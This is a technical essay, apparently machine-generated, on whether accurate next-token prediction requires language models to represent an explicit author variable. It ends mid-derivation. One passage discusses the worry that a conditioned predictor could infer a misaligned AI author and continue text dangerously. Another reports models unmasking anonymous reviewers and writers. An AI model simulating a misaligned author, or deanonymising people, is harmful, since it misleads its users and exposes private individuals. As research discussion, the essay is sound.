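# Does accurate next-token prediction require an explicit author variable?

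## What a next-token predictor is, and what inferring an author would mean

A next-token predictor is a model that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Large language models such as GPT and Claude begin as next-token predictors. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train them on an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and conversations. People wrote most of this text, and AI systems wrote a growing share. These authors differ in what they believe, how they spell and what they are likely to write next. A predictor that ignored these differences would predict badly, which suggests that a good one infers who is writing. People disagree about whether it has to, and about what "infer" could mean for a neural network.

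### Prediction, log loss and latent variables

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution, $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$, over the next token given the tokens before it. Training scores each prediction by its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3 bits, and 1 gives zero. Averaged over many texts, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Even then it stays above zero, because most sentences can continue in several ways. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes this remaining loss as the irreducible uncertainty of the task.

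Some of what shapes the next token does not appear in the text. A latent variable is a quantity of this sort, and *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) builds its statistical model on one: nature first draws a hidden context for the whole document, then draws the tokens given that context. The author is an obvious candidate, along with the topic, the date and the purpose of the text. Write $a$ for the author and $x_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ tokens. Then

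$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\sum_a P(a\mid x_{1:t})\;P(x_{t+1}\mid a,\,x_{1:t}).$$

The factor $P(a\mid x_{1:t})$ is the author posterior, the probability of each possible author given the text so far. Bayes' rule gives this probability by multiplying how common each author is by how probable the text would be if that author wrote it, then rescaling the results to sum to one.

Suppose Ann and Bob each wrote half of the texts in a collection, and the only task is to predict whether the next word with two spellings will be spelled the British or the American way. Ann picks the British spelling nine times in ten and Bob one time in ten, independently each time. After one British spelling in a text, the posterior probability that Ann wrote it is 0.9, and the probability that the next spelling is also British is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

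| Spellings so far | Posterior for Ann | Chance that the next is British |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| British | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| American | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| British, British | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| British, American | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| American, British | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| American, American | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Real predictors do not have such a table. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of neural network that works in layers. In each of several dozen layers, the network computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every position in the text. A mechanism called attention lets the state at one position draw on the states at earlier positions but never on later ones (Laubrock 2026, *Represented but misread*). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the state at a position as a "residual stream", the running sum of the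 token's initial encoding and everything the layers have added since. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. After the last layer, the network rescales the final state, multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni 2026, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*). Anything the text reveals about its author can therefore affect the next token only through this final state. All the intermediate numbers in this process are called the model's activations.

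### Where the question comes from

The question arose from a practical proposal in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) to get useful work out of powerful predictors by choosing the text that they continue. If that text is the opening of a research report of the kind that able humans would write, the most likely continuation is the rest of the report. Hubinger and colleagues call this conditioning, and they count fine-tuning (further training on selected material) as another way of doing it. A conditioned predictor continues as if the chosen text had really occurred. In their picture, the predictor contains hidden states that represent aspects of the world. It infers which states most likely produced the text, then uses them to predict what comes next.

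The proposal works only if the model infers a human author. Hubinger and colleagues feared that it might instead infer an AI author, whose continuation could be dangerous if that AI were misaligned. The prior probability of an AI author rises as AI systems write more of the internet, and impressive text becomes stronger evidence of one as those systems improve. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to chess, where an exceptionally strong game in 1990 had most likely been played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 had almost certainly been played by a machine.

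They also printed a sample from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 family. It wrote a bland essay on the future of AI that ended with the sentence "This article was written by an AI writer." When the byline came at the top instead, the model filled in the name Sophia. The essay's prose may have shifted the prediction towards an AI author, or bylines at the end may just be typical of AI articles. The paper notes that OpenAI had also fine-tuned this model to follow instructions, which may have biased it towards describing itself as an AI, so the sample is only suggestive.

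The fear may be misplaced, though, since it is hard to see how a predictor could infer an AI author if language models cannot tell AI text from human text. Hubinger and colleagues listed models' ability to make this judgement among their open problems, and several later results looked poor. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked which of ten systems had generated a text did little better than chance. Laubrock asked six base models (models with pretraining only) whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Their answers did not separate the two and often ranked them the wrong way round.

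The premise no longer holds for the strongest models. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and a simple prompt, with no tools. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, matching the commercial detector Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 55% when asked who wrote the prose, where guessing gives about 50%.

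That does not confirm the fear. The models in this test are assistants, which developers have trained well beyond prediction, and in this experiment they gave their evidence along with their verdict. A model trained only to predict text does not answer a question about authorship when it continues a report. We need to know what counts as inferring an author before we can tell whether a detection score (a measure of how well a model's answers separate AI-written from human-written text) is evidence about what happens during the continuation.

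### Three claims

Someone who says that a predictor infers its author may have any of three claims in mind.

The behavioural claim is that the model's predictions match those of a reader who had inferred the author. It concerns only the model's outputs. For Ann and Bob, the claim is that the model produces the right-hand column of the table.

The decoding claim is that an outside observer can recover the author posterior from the activations. Researchers usually attempt this with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, with weights fitted on labelled examples. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) used classifiers on activations and found a strong linear signal separating AI-generated from human summaries of news articles, even when the summaries were very short. A probe that sorts texts into two classes recovers less than a full posterior, but this is the evidence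 researchers most often have.

The stronger, causal claim is that an identifiable part of the model carries the author posterior, and that the posterior affects predictions through that part. Overwriting that part would then change the predictions just as a change of author would. Such a part is an explicit author variable. A LessWrong comment about *the persona selection model* quotes a scenario with a literal example, in which the pretrained model has "author simulator" circuitry and additional circuitry selects which author properties to feed into it.

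A model can satisfy the behavioural claim perfectly without an explicit author variable. If we delete the middle column of the table, we are left with a lookup table that anyone could compile by counting how often each spelling followed each history, without suspecting that two people wrote the texts. Its predictions still agree with Bayes' rule in every row. The decoding claim also holds, though trivially, since an observer who sees which row is in use can calculate the posterior from it. But the table has no author setting to overwrite, so making it write like Ann throughout would mean changing each row to 0.9 separately.

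No such table could cover real language. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the low end of the range in *Generalization Bounds*, there are 900 million possible two-token histories. A network has to compress these histories, and compression might well favour an author variable. The table shows only that good predictions do not prove that a model has one. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that a network can give exactly the right token probabilities while its internal state drifts in directions that the output step ignores. Low log loss by itself therefore does not show that the internal state is correct.

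Inferring causation from decoding is just as uncertain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that an observer can decode from information that later computation uses, and recommends removing or altering the information to see whether behaviour changes. Researchers who have done this have often found that the two differ. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a probe's accuracy did not track how much the model's behaviour depended on the information the probe decoded. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches of both kinds in image models that count objects. Probes could easily decode the count from certain final-layer states that no longer affected the answer, while swapping certain middle-layer states flipped the answer even though probes could decode little from them.

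A model's answers also don't reliably show what can be decoded from it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal counterexample, in which a model always picks the same label even though the score it assigns to the other label determines the correct label exactly.

Andreas ran a small experiment that is relevant to all three claims. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each with ten propositions, for an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and the third type believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas then trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that passes a single running state from token to token, on the articles without author labels. Of the trained network's own articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33%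 with a B-type author, and the rest only with the third type. A linear probe on the state at the fifth token identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average state from A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

This is good evidence that author information was present and that the state carrying it steered the text. It is weaker evidence for an explicit author variable, because Andreas replaced the whole state, which held little besides author information in such a simple world. Andreas also discusses a finer-grained case from Radford and colleagues (2017), who trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. Fixing that neuron high or low controlled the sentiment of the text the network generated. The neuron is a distinct, causal variable,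 but it represents an attitude rather than an author's identity.

### Which author?

"The author" can mean a named person, a type of person, a human as opposed to an AI, or the model itself. A predictor's success at inferring one of these is weak evidence that it can infer the others.

A model's ability to name a writer depends on how much of that person's writing was in its training data. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of some 15,000 anonymous reviews from the 2020 ICML machine-learning conference. The reviewers' names had never been public. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer for 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, but for under 2% of texts by authors it rated as unknown. The journalist Kelsey Piper tested this ability informally for *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* in The Argument. Claude Opus 4.7 named her from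 125 words of an unpublished draft, though the reasons it gave for its guesses were often nonsense. It failed to name a friend who had little writing online, but guessed two other people from the same chat group instead.

That near miss suggests how a type of author can stand in for a person. For most writers, a predictor can use nothing more specific than a type, such as a profession, a region, a set of beliefs, or a circle of friends with shared habits of phrase. Andreas's A-type and B-type authors are types in this sense. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses "personas" for the real and fictional characters that a model learns to simulate in pretraining, and many of these are also types.

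Because a person and an AI can both contribute to a text, Desai and colleagues ask separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote the prose for every fully human text in their sample, but only 81% of the time when an AI had written up or polished a person's ideas. Knowing that an AI wrote a text is also not enough to identify which one. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but it never named the exact model for any of the 24 systems released in 2026.

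The model itself is an unusual author to infer. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if a predictor took itself to be the writer, no prediction would be wrong, since whatever it produced would be what it would have written. Asvin G. and Lindsey found signs of self-recognition in the entropy of models' predictions, a measure of how widely the probabilities spread. Each of five post-trained models predicted with lower entropy when processing its own responses than when processing those of the other four. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest this is because a model's outputs never come back to it as inputs in pretraining, so nothing rewards it for recognising them.

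What people write depends on the world around them, so a predictor has to infer more than an author, of whatever kind. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues reject the idea that a capable model simulates only a single author.

### Four positions

One view is that accurately predicting text by many different people requires a model of who is writing. Marks and colleagues, for example, say that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires a model of Obama. A second view is that the predictions depend on the author, but no separate part of the network has to represent the author, so the author information need only be implicit. A third is that style, genre and setting predict the next token well enough without inferring an author. A fourth is that a model can contain author information and still misclassify the text when someone asks about it, because the failure can occur at readout, the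 step that turns information inside a model into an answer.

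## The argument that a good predictor must infer who is writing

The argument for an author model starts from the fact that many authors wrote the training text, usually one per document, and are often not identified in it. Under these conditions, Bayes' rule determines the best possible next-token prediction, but claims about the network's internals need further premises.

### The best prediction is a weighted sum over authors

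Ann and Bob can illustrate the argument again, with slightly weaker habits. Each wrote half of the texts, and each text is a string of 1s and 0s. Ann writes 1 with probability 0.8 and Bob with probability 0.2, independently at every token.

The probability of the next token is the probability of the text with that token added, divided by the probability of the text without it. Splitting both over the possible authors gives

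$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{P(x_{1:t+1})}{P(x_{1:t})}=\frac{\sum_a P(a)\,P(x_{1:t}\mid a)\,P(x_{t+1}\mid a,x_{1:t})}{\sum_b P(b)\,P(x_{1:t}\mid b)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability that author $a$ wrote the text so far is $P(a\mid x_{1:t}) = P(a)\,P(x_{1:t}\mid a)/P(x_{1:t})$. The best prediction of the next token is therefore an average of each author's next-token distribution, weighted by this probability.

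Ann writes a 1 with probability 0.8 and Bob with probability 0.2; otherwise they write a 0. The odds that Ann is the writer start even, and each 1 multiplies them by four while each 0 divides them by four. If $d$ is the number of 1s minus the number of 0s, the odds are $4^d$ to 1. If the posterior probability of Ann is $p$, the next token is a 1 with probability $0.8p+0.2(1-p)$.

| Ones minus zeros ($d$) | Odds, Ann to Bob | Posterior for Ann | Chance that the next token is 1 |
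|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 to 4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Training with log loss pushes a model towards these numbers. If the true next-token probabilities are $P$ and a predictor uses $Q$, its expected loss exceeds the minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, which is zero only when $Q$ equals $P$. Suppose the text so far is a single 1. The right prediction, 0.68, has an expected loss of 0.904 bits. A predictor that ignores the evidence and predicts 0.5 has an expected loss of 1 bit, and one that is certain Ann is writing and predicts 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.962 bits. Log loss therefore rewards the right degree of confidence about the author, as well as the right guess.

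The hidden variable in the derivation need not be an author. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, obtain the same formula for documents about hidden topics. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, draw the strongest conclusion from it. They argue that in-context learning, where a model predicts better as it reads more of a text, is mathematically inevitable for a model that successfully minimises its loss, whatever its architecture. They write the average loss as a sum with one term for each position. Each term reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities match the true ones in every context that occurs. If the texts come from several sources, a model can match those probabilities only by narrowing down the source as it reads.

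Training can produce a nearly optimal predictor, at least for sources this simple. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained a small two-layer transformer on this example, which they describe as coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. They never told it which coin had produced a sequence. Over 256 predictions, its total loss exceeded that of the exact Bayesian formula by 0.0017 bits, with a standard error of 0.0013. They trained a second transformer on coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, then tested both on the two-coin sequences. The first transformer's loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the corresponding Bayesian predictors. So the first transformer had learned that there were only two kinds of source, and it used this knowledge about as well as possible.

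### What inferring the author is worth

A predictor given the author's identity has an expected loss of $-0.8\log_2 0.8-0.2\log_2 0.2=0.722$ bits a token, whether the author is Ann or Bob. A predictor that never updates stays at 0.5 and loses 1 bit a token. The difference is 0.278 bits a token, or 278 bits over 1,000 tokens. The Bayesian predictor makes the same first prediction as the one that never updates, but soon does almost as well as the one given the author's identity.

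| Tokens | Total loss, knows the author | Total loss, infers the author | Total loss, never updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.17 | 2.76 | 3 |
| 10 | 7.22 | 8.15 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 721.9 | 722.9 | 1,000 |

The gap between the second and third columns never exceeds 1 bit, however long the text. The proof is short. The probability that the mixture assigns to a whole text is a sum over authors, so it is at least as large as the true author's own term:

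$$P(x_{1:n})=\sum_b P(b)\,P(x_{1:n}\mid b)\;\ge\;P(a)\,P(x_{1:n}\mid a).$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

$$-\log_2 P(x_{1:n})\;\le\;-\log_2 P(x_{1:n}\mid a)+\log_2\frac{1}{P(a)}.$$

The left side is the total log loss of the predictor that infers the author, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the text. The first term on the right is the total log loss of the predictor that knows the author. The difference between these losses is at most $\log_2\frac{1}{P(a)}$ for every text. The average of this limit over authors is the entropy of the author, $H(A)=\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{1}{P(a)}$, which is 1 bit for two equally likely authors. The exact average difference is $H(A)-H(A\mid X_{1:n})$, the average amount by which the text reduces uncertainty about the author. For Ann and Bob this is 0.93 bits after ten tokens,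 so all later tokens together can add at most 0.07 bits.

A label naming the author saves at most one bit for a predictor that already infers the author well. The inference itself saves $0.278n$ bits over $n$ tokens, minus at most 1 bit, and this saving grows with the length of the text. The bound therefore doesn't show that authorship hardly matters to prediction.

The bound rises slowly with the number of authors. For a billion equally likely authors, $H(A)$ is about 30 bits, regardless of the text's length. The amount of text needed to identify the source also rises slowly. In Cagnetta and Christensen's model, the posterior probability of each wrong topic shrinks exponentially with the length of the text, so the number of tokens needed to identify one of $D$ topics grows only as the logarithm of $D$.

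Feder and Urbanke measured both quantities in a harder case. Each of 16 tokens stood for a pair of hidden values, one with two possibilities and one with eight, and each value followed its own pattern over time. The table matching tokens to pairs changed from one sequence to the next. About 259 million tables were possible, so knowing the table could save an ideal Bayesian predictor at most just under 28 bits. It saved 27.5 bits over 1,024 predictions. Over the same predictions, two-layer transformers lost 105 to 108 bits more than the ideal predictor did without the table. At the end they were still losing about 0.1 bits more per token, and predicted slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer models with four times the training data reduced the total extra loss to about 9 bits. A model that infers poorly can therefore lose far more bits than a label could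 save a model that infers well.

The bound assumes that the mixture includes the author. Suppose a stranger writes 1 with probability 0.4. If a predictor allows only for Ann and Bob, the probability it assigns to Bob will approach 1, and by Feder and Urbanke's calculation it will keep losing 0.151 bits a token, however long the text is. The bound also assumes one author per text. If Ann writes 64 tokens and Bob takes over, the predictor will favor Ann for roughly the next 64 tokens, until his 0s cancel her surplus of 1s. For most of that time it loses about 1.2 bits a token more than it would if it used Bob's probabilities. A mixture that also allowed for joint texts would avoid most of this loss, but its $H(A)$ would be larger.

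The saving also depends on how often the author affects the next token. In the example every token depends on who is writing, but in real text many do not. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* builds this into its model of text by giving each next-token probability two factors, one common to all documents and one that depends on the document's hidden context. "Yesterday, the weather was" probably continues with "nice" or "bad" whoever is writing. If Ann and Bob differed at only one token in a hundred, inferring the author would save at most 2.78 bits over 1,000 tokens, or less than 0.003 bits a token. A model could ignore which of them is writing and still be a very good predictor.

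Real authors differ in more than one habit, and their beliefs and purposes affect whole paragraphs. The argument is most persuasive for differences like these.

### Andreas on beliefs, goals and intentions

In December 2022, Andreas described a text as the product of an agent who has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be. The agent forms an intention to communicate something based on these beliefs and desires, and the intention produces the words. A language model is given only the words, so Andreas argued that it has to infer the agent's beliefs, desires and intention to predict them well.

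Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes rutabagas are sentient, so the model cannot rely on having seen many such texts. A plausible continuation depends on what else a person who believed it would be likely to believe, so a model of how beliefs relate to each other would help much more than a table of remembered continuations.

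Andreas claims that current models, when predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text, and of other agents the text mentions. Andreas also claims that these representations affect the model's predictions in the way an agent's state affects what the agent says. Both claims go further than the formula for Ann and Bob, which concerns only the output probabilities.

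The toy encyclopedia, where a network learned to tell apart authors with different beliefs, illustrates both claims. For real text, Andreas relies on three earlier studies, one each for intentions, beliefs and desires. For intentions, Andreas cites Radford and colleagues' sentiment neuron, which predicted whether a review's rating was favourable with 92% accuracy, although the network had never seen a rating in training. For beliefs, Andreas cites Li and colleagues (2021), who applied two pretrained models, BART and T5, to text adventures and descriptions of simple laboratory procedures. Linear probes recovered facts about the objects in these texts with up to 97% accuracy, including facts that the texts implied but did not state. When Li and colleagues edited the representation of a beaker to make the beaker empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out.

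The evidence on desires comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that Lin and colleagues (2022) chose because the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of the model's answers were true with an ordinary prompt. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought about them carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Neither of these two prompts contained information about the test questions.

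The three studies support the claims to different degrees. The sentiment neuron and beaker studies both provide causal evidence, but a model that only tracked the described world would behave the same way in the beaker study, because its texts contain no second author who thinks the beaker is full. The TruthfulQA result shows that a description of the author changes what the model writes, but not where in the network that happens.

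Andreas did not think the models of 2022 were good at any of this, and described these results as "narrow slices useful for specific tasks". Even with Professor Smith, 42% of the answers were wrong. In one sample from text-davinci-002, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that their mother always made it for them in childhood. The sentences are grammatical, but no author with coherent beliefs would write them together. Andreas suggests several reasons for such failures. Models that must discover hidden variables without labels often learn the wrong ones. The context windows of the time, a few thousand tokens, were too short to hold a person's full state of mind. And a network with a fixed number of layers cannot do the open-ended search that planning may require. Context windows have since become much longer, and models now reason at length before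 they answer, so the last two limits are less restrictive now.

One remedy Andreas proposes is to label a small number of training documents with their authors' beliefs and goals. These labels could help a network that has not yet learned what to infer, like Feder and Urbanke's two-layer models. The $H(A)$ bound does not rule this out, because it applies to a predictor that already infers the author as well as possible.

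More recent statements of the view are less hedged. In its account of the persona selection model, Anthropic discusses a story in which David must decide whether to give his friend Linda a good job reference. Anthropic claims that completing the story "requires modeling the beliefs, intentions, and desires" of both characters and of the implied author, whereas Andreas had written only that models "sometimes infer" such things. The mathematics supports "requires" as a claim about predictions, but extending the claim to the network's internal states requires a result about those states.

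### A theorem about the final layer

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer one. They suppose that a set of hidden concepts $c$, each with a limited number of possible values, generates both the text so far, $x$, and the next token, $y$. An author could be one of these concepts. Their theorem states that, under certain assumptions, the network's final state $f(x)$ is approximately

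$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\log p(c\mid x)\big]+b.$$

The bracket contains the log posterior probability of every combination of concept values. The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are the same for all texts. Every number in the final state would then be a weighted sum of these log posteriors plus a constant, which would explain why linear probes so often succeed.

The logarithms come from Bayes' rule. If the next token depends on the text only through the concepts, then for every $c$

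$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(y\mid c)+\log p(c\mid x)-\log p(c\mid x,y).$$

Liu and colleagues average this over $c$, weighting each value by $p(c\mid y)$. On the network's side, $\log p(y\mid x)$ is the final state multiplied by the output matrix's row for that token, $g(y)$, minus a normalising term that is the same for all tokens. Subtracting the equation for a reference token $y_0$ removes this term:

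$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)=\sum_c\big[p(c\mid y)-p(c\mid y_0)\big]\log p(c\mid x)+\text{constant}-\text{remainder}.$$

With enough different tokens $y$, one can solve these equations for $f(x)$. The remainder comes from the terms $\log p(c\mid x,y)$, and several of the assumptions are there to make it negligible.

| Assumption | What it means for authorship |
|---|---|
| The next token depends on the earlier text only through the concepts | The author alone is not enough, since grammar links neighbouring words. The concepts must include syntax, topic and everything else that matters |
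| The model's probabilities equal the true ones | Real models only approach this |
| The output matrix has enough tokens with sufficiently different rows | Easy to satisfy with a large vocabulary |
| The text and the next token together leave almost no doubt about any concept | Plausible late in a long text by a familiar author, false in the opening lines |
| No single token in the chosen set changes the probabilities of the concepts much by itself | Plausible for ordinary words |
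| Whichever of these tokens comes next, the posterior given text and token stays nearly the same | Plausible once the text has settled the matter |

The theorem does not apply to the Ann and Bob example, because a single token gives too much information about the author. With only two possible tokens, the loss determines only the log odds of a 1 against a 0 in the final state. Each additional 1 in the text raises the log posterior odds on Ann by 2 bits, without limit. Without the remainder, the equation above would give log odds for the next token of 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6 bits at $d=1$, 2 and 3. The correct values are 1.09, 1.70 and 1.92, and they can never exceed 2, because even Ann writes 1 only four times as often as 0. The state that produces the best prediction therefore levels off while the log posterior odds keep rising, so the relation between them is nonlinear.

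Even where the theorem applies, the final state may not determine the whole posterior. The abstract on the conference page for *I Predict Therefore I Am* calls the linear map invertible, which would mean that it does, but the theorem itself gives a matrix with one row for each number in the state and one column for each combination of concept values. Twenty-seven yes-or-no concepts have 134 million combinations, far more than the few thousand numbers in a typical model's state, so many different posteriors must produce the same state. The state may therefore preserve some facts about the author and lose others.

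The experiments on real models test only a consequence of the theorem. Liu and colleagues took 27 concepts, each with pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. For each concept, they computed the average change in representation between paired words and trained a linear classifier. In Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, each classifier aligned with the average change for its own concept and much less with those for other concepts. This is good evidence that these models represent simple word-level concepts linearly. The experiments did not test author identity, which is a property of a whole document.

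An earlier theory by Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, made two stronger assumptions: that every concept is yes-or-no, and that the next token reveals the value of every concept. This suits words like "king" and "queen", but the word "the" does not reveal who wrote it. Liu and colleagues dropped both assumptions, so their theorem can include an author among its concepts. Jiang and colleagues also found that gradient descent, the usual training method, can itself produce linear representations through the way it adjusts a network's weights. If they are right, a concept's linear form may partly reflect how networks learn, as well as what prediction requires.

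### From matching predictions to an author variable

The argument proves the behavioural claim for an optimal predictor. If the texts come from a mixture of authors and the predictor has the lowest possible expected log loss, its probabilities equal those of a reader who weighs the authors by Bayes' rule. This is guaranteed for every text that the mixture can produce, but not for other text.

The guarantee is weaker for a predictor that is good but not optimal. If a model's loss is within 0.01 bits per token of the minimum, its predictions diverge from the ideal ones by at most 0.01 bits per token on average. Such a model could still ignore an author difference that would reduce its loss by less than that. The amount of training data matters too. In Cagnetta and Christensen's experiments, a one-layer transformer learned the particular topics in its training data only once the training tokens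 outnumbered the probabilities needed to describe those topics. With many topics and less data, it predicted well using a general counting rule that doesn't require a list of topics. Most people contribute little to a training corpus, so a model may have learned about their type of writer but not about them individually.

Optimal prediction also does not require a model to distinguish authors who write alike. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on a mixture of three families of sources, two of which can produce identical sources. They prove that even an infinitely long text may not be enough to determine which family produced it. In such cases, the ideal predictor does not settle on one family, and this does not make its predictions worse.

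The decoding claim also requires that different posteriors lead to different predictions, or that the network keep them distinct for some other reason. The first condition holds with Ann and Bob. If $q$ is the predicted probability of a 1, the posterior for Ann is $(q-0.2)/0.6$, so it can be calculated from the output. Suppose we add a third author, Cy, who writes 1 half of the time, and all three are equally likely. The posterior for Cy is one third before the text begins and 98% after ten 1s and ten 0s. The best prediction is 0.5 both times, so the posterior can no longer be calculated from the output.

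The two situations differ further ahead. Two 1s in a row have probability 0.25 if Cy is certainly writing, and 0.34 if the writer is equally likely to be Ann or Bob. Riechers and colleagues therefore define a predictive state as the set of all histories that lead to the same probabilities for the entire future, and point out that merging two such states would make later predictions worse. An LSTM like the one Andreas trained has to keep such states distinct, because its running state is all it retains of the text. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so the loss doesn't force it to hold the full posterior at any one position. It may do so anyway, and experiments on belief states test whether it does. A linear probe can recover the information only if it is represented linearly, which Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees only under its assumptions.

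The causal claim also requires that the network compute its predictions from the posterior, in a part that one could find and overwrite. The usual reason to expect this is compression, since a network could store each author's habits once and combine them with a running estimate of who is writing. But compression favours any compact summary, including one that isn't about authors. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* finds that even when a state summarises everything relevant to prediction, the data determine how it evolves only up to a change of coordinates, so no single direction in the state has to represent the author.

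Feder and Urbanke are careful on this point. They suggest that attention collects counts from the text and that later parts of each layer turn the counts into a prediction, but they present this as a hypothesis, and they state that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation". In the two-author example, a network could count 1s and 0s and apply the formula

$$P(\text{next token is }1)=0.2+\frac{0.6}{1+4^{-d}}.$$

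The fraction $1/(1+4^{-d})$ is the posterior probability that Ann is writing, but a network that had learned to map $d$ directly to the prediction would not need to compute this fraction separately.

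## The reply that author information need not sit in a variable of its own

A small change to this formula removes the posterior from view. Over a common denominator it becomes

$$P(\text{next token is }1)=\frac{0.8\cdot 4^{d}+0.2}{4^{d}+1},$$

where $d$ is still the number of 1s minus the number of 0s. A programmer who had never heard of Ann and Bob could find the constants by trial and error, and the result would be the best possible predictor of their texts.

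Log loss is the same for both versions because it depends only on a model's probabilities, not on how the model computes them. Liu and colleagues needed further assumptions to draw a conclusion about the network's final state from matching probabilities.

One can object that the count is only the posterior in another form, since $2d$ is the log odds on Ann in bits. But that formula holds only for Ann and Bob. Predicting text from other populations of authors requires similar counts but a different formula.

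### Counting that amounts to Bayesian inference

Suppose that every text has a new author, who writes 1 with a fixed probability $\theta$, and that $\theta$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After $n$ tokens, $k$ of them 1s, the best prediction is Laplace's rule, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace:

$$P(\text{next token is }1)=\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

The rule amounts to adding one imaginary 1 and one imaginary 0 to the text and taking the share of 1s. It mentions no author and no probability distribution over $\theta$. Yet it is exactly what Bayes' rule gives. An author with bias $\theta$ produces the text with probability $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$, so the probability of the text followed by a 1, divided by the probability of the text, is

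$$\frac{\int_0^1\theta^{k+1}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta}=\frac{(k+1)!\,(n-k)!}{(n+2)!}\cdot\frac{(n+1)!}{k!\,(n-k)!}=\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

After ten 1s and five 0s, Laplace's rule gives 0.65, while the formula for Ann and Bob gives 0.80. After thirty 1s in a row, they give 0.97 and 0.80. Both predictors count 1s and 0s. Each predictor's information about the population of authors is in the formula that turns the counts into a prediction. In a trained network, that information is in the weights.

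Laplace's rule also describes a process with no hidden author. Pólya's urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. Each ball drawn at random is returned along with another of the same colour. After $n$ draws, $k$ of them white, the urn holds $k+1$ white balls among $n+2$, so the chance of drawing white next is again $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Nobody chose a bias at the start, but no statistical test on the sequence of colours could distinguish the urn from a source that picks a bias once and keeps it.

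The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti found the general fact behind this coincidence. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability. Laplace's rule has this property: 110 has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, and 101 has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which are both 1/12. By de Finetti's theorem, any exchangeable sequence that could go on forever has the same probabilities as a process in two stages. The process first draws a hidden parameter $\theta$, then draws every item independently given $\theta$:

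$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid\theta)\,d\theta.$$

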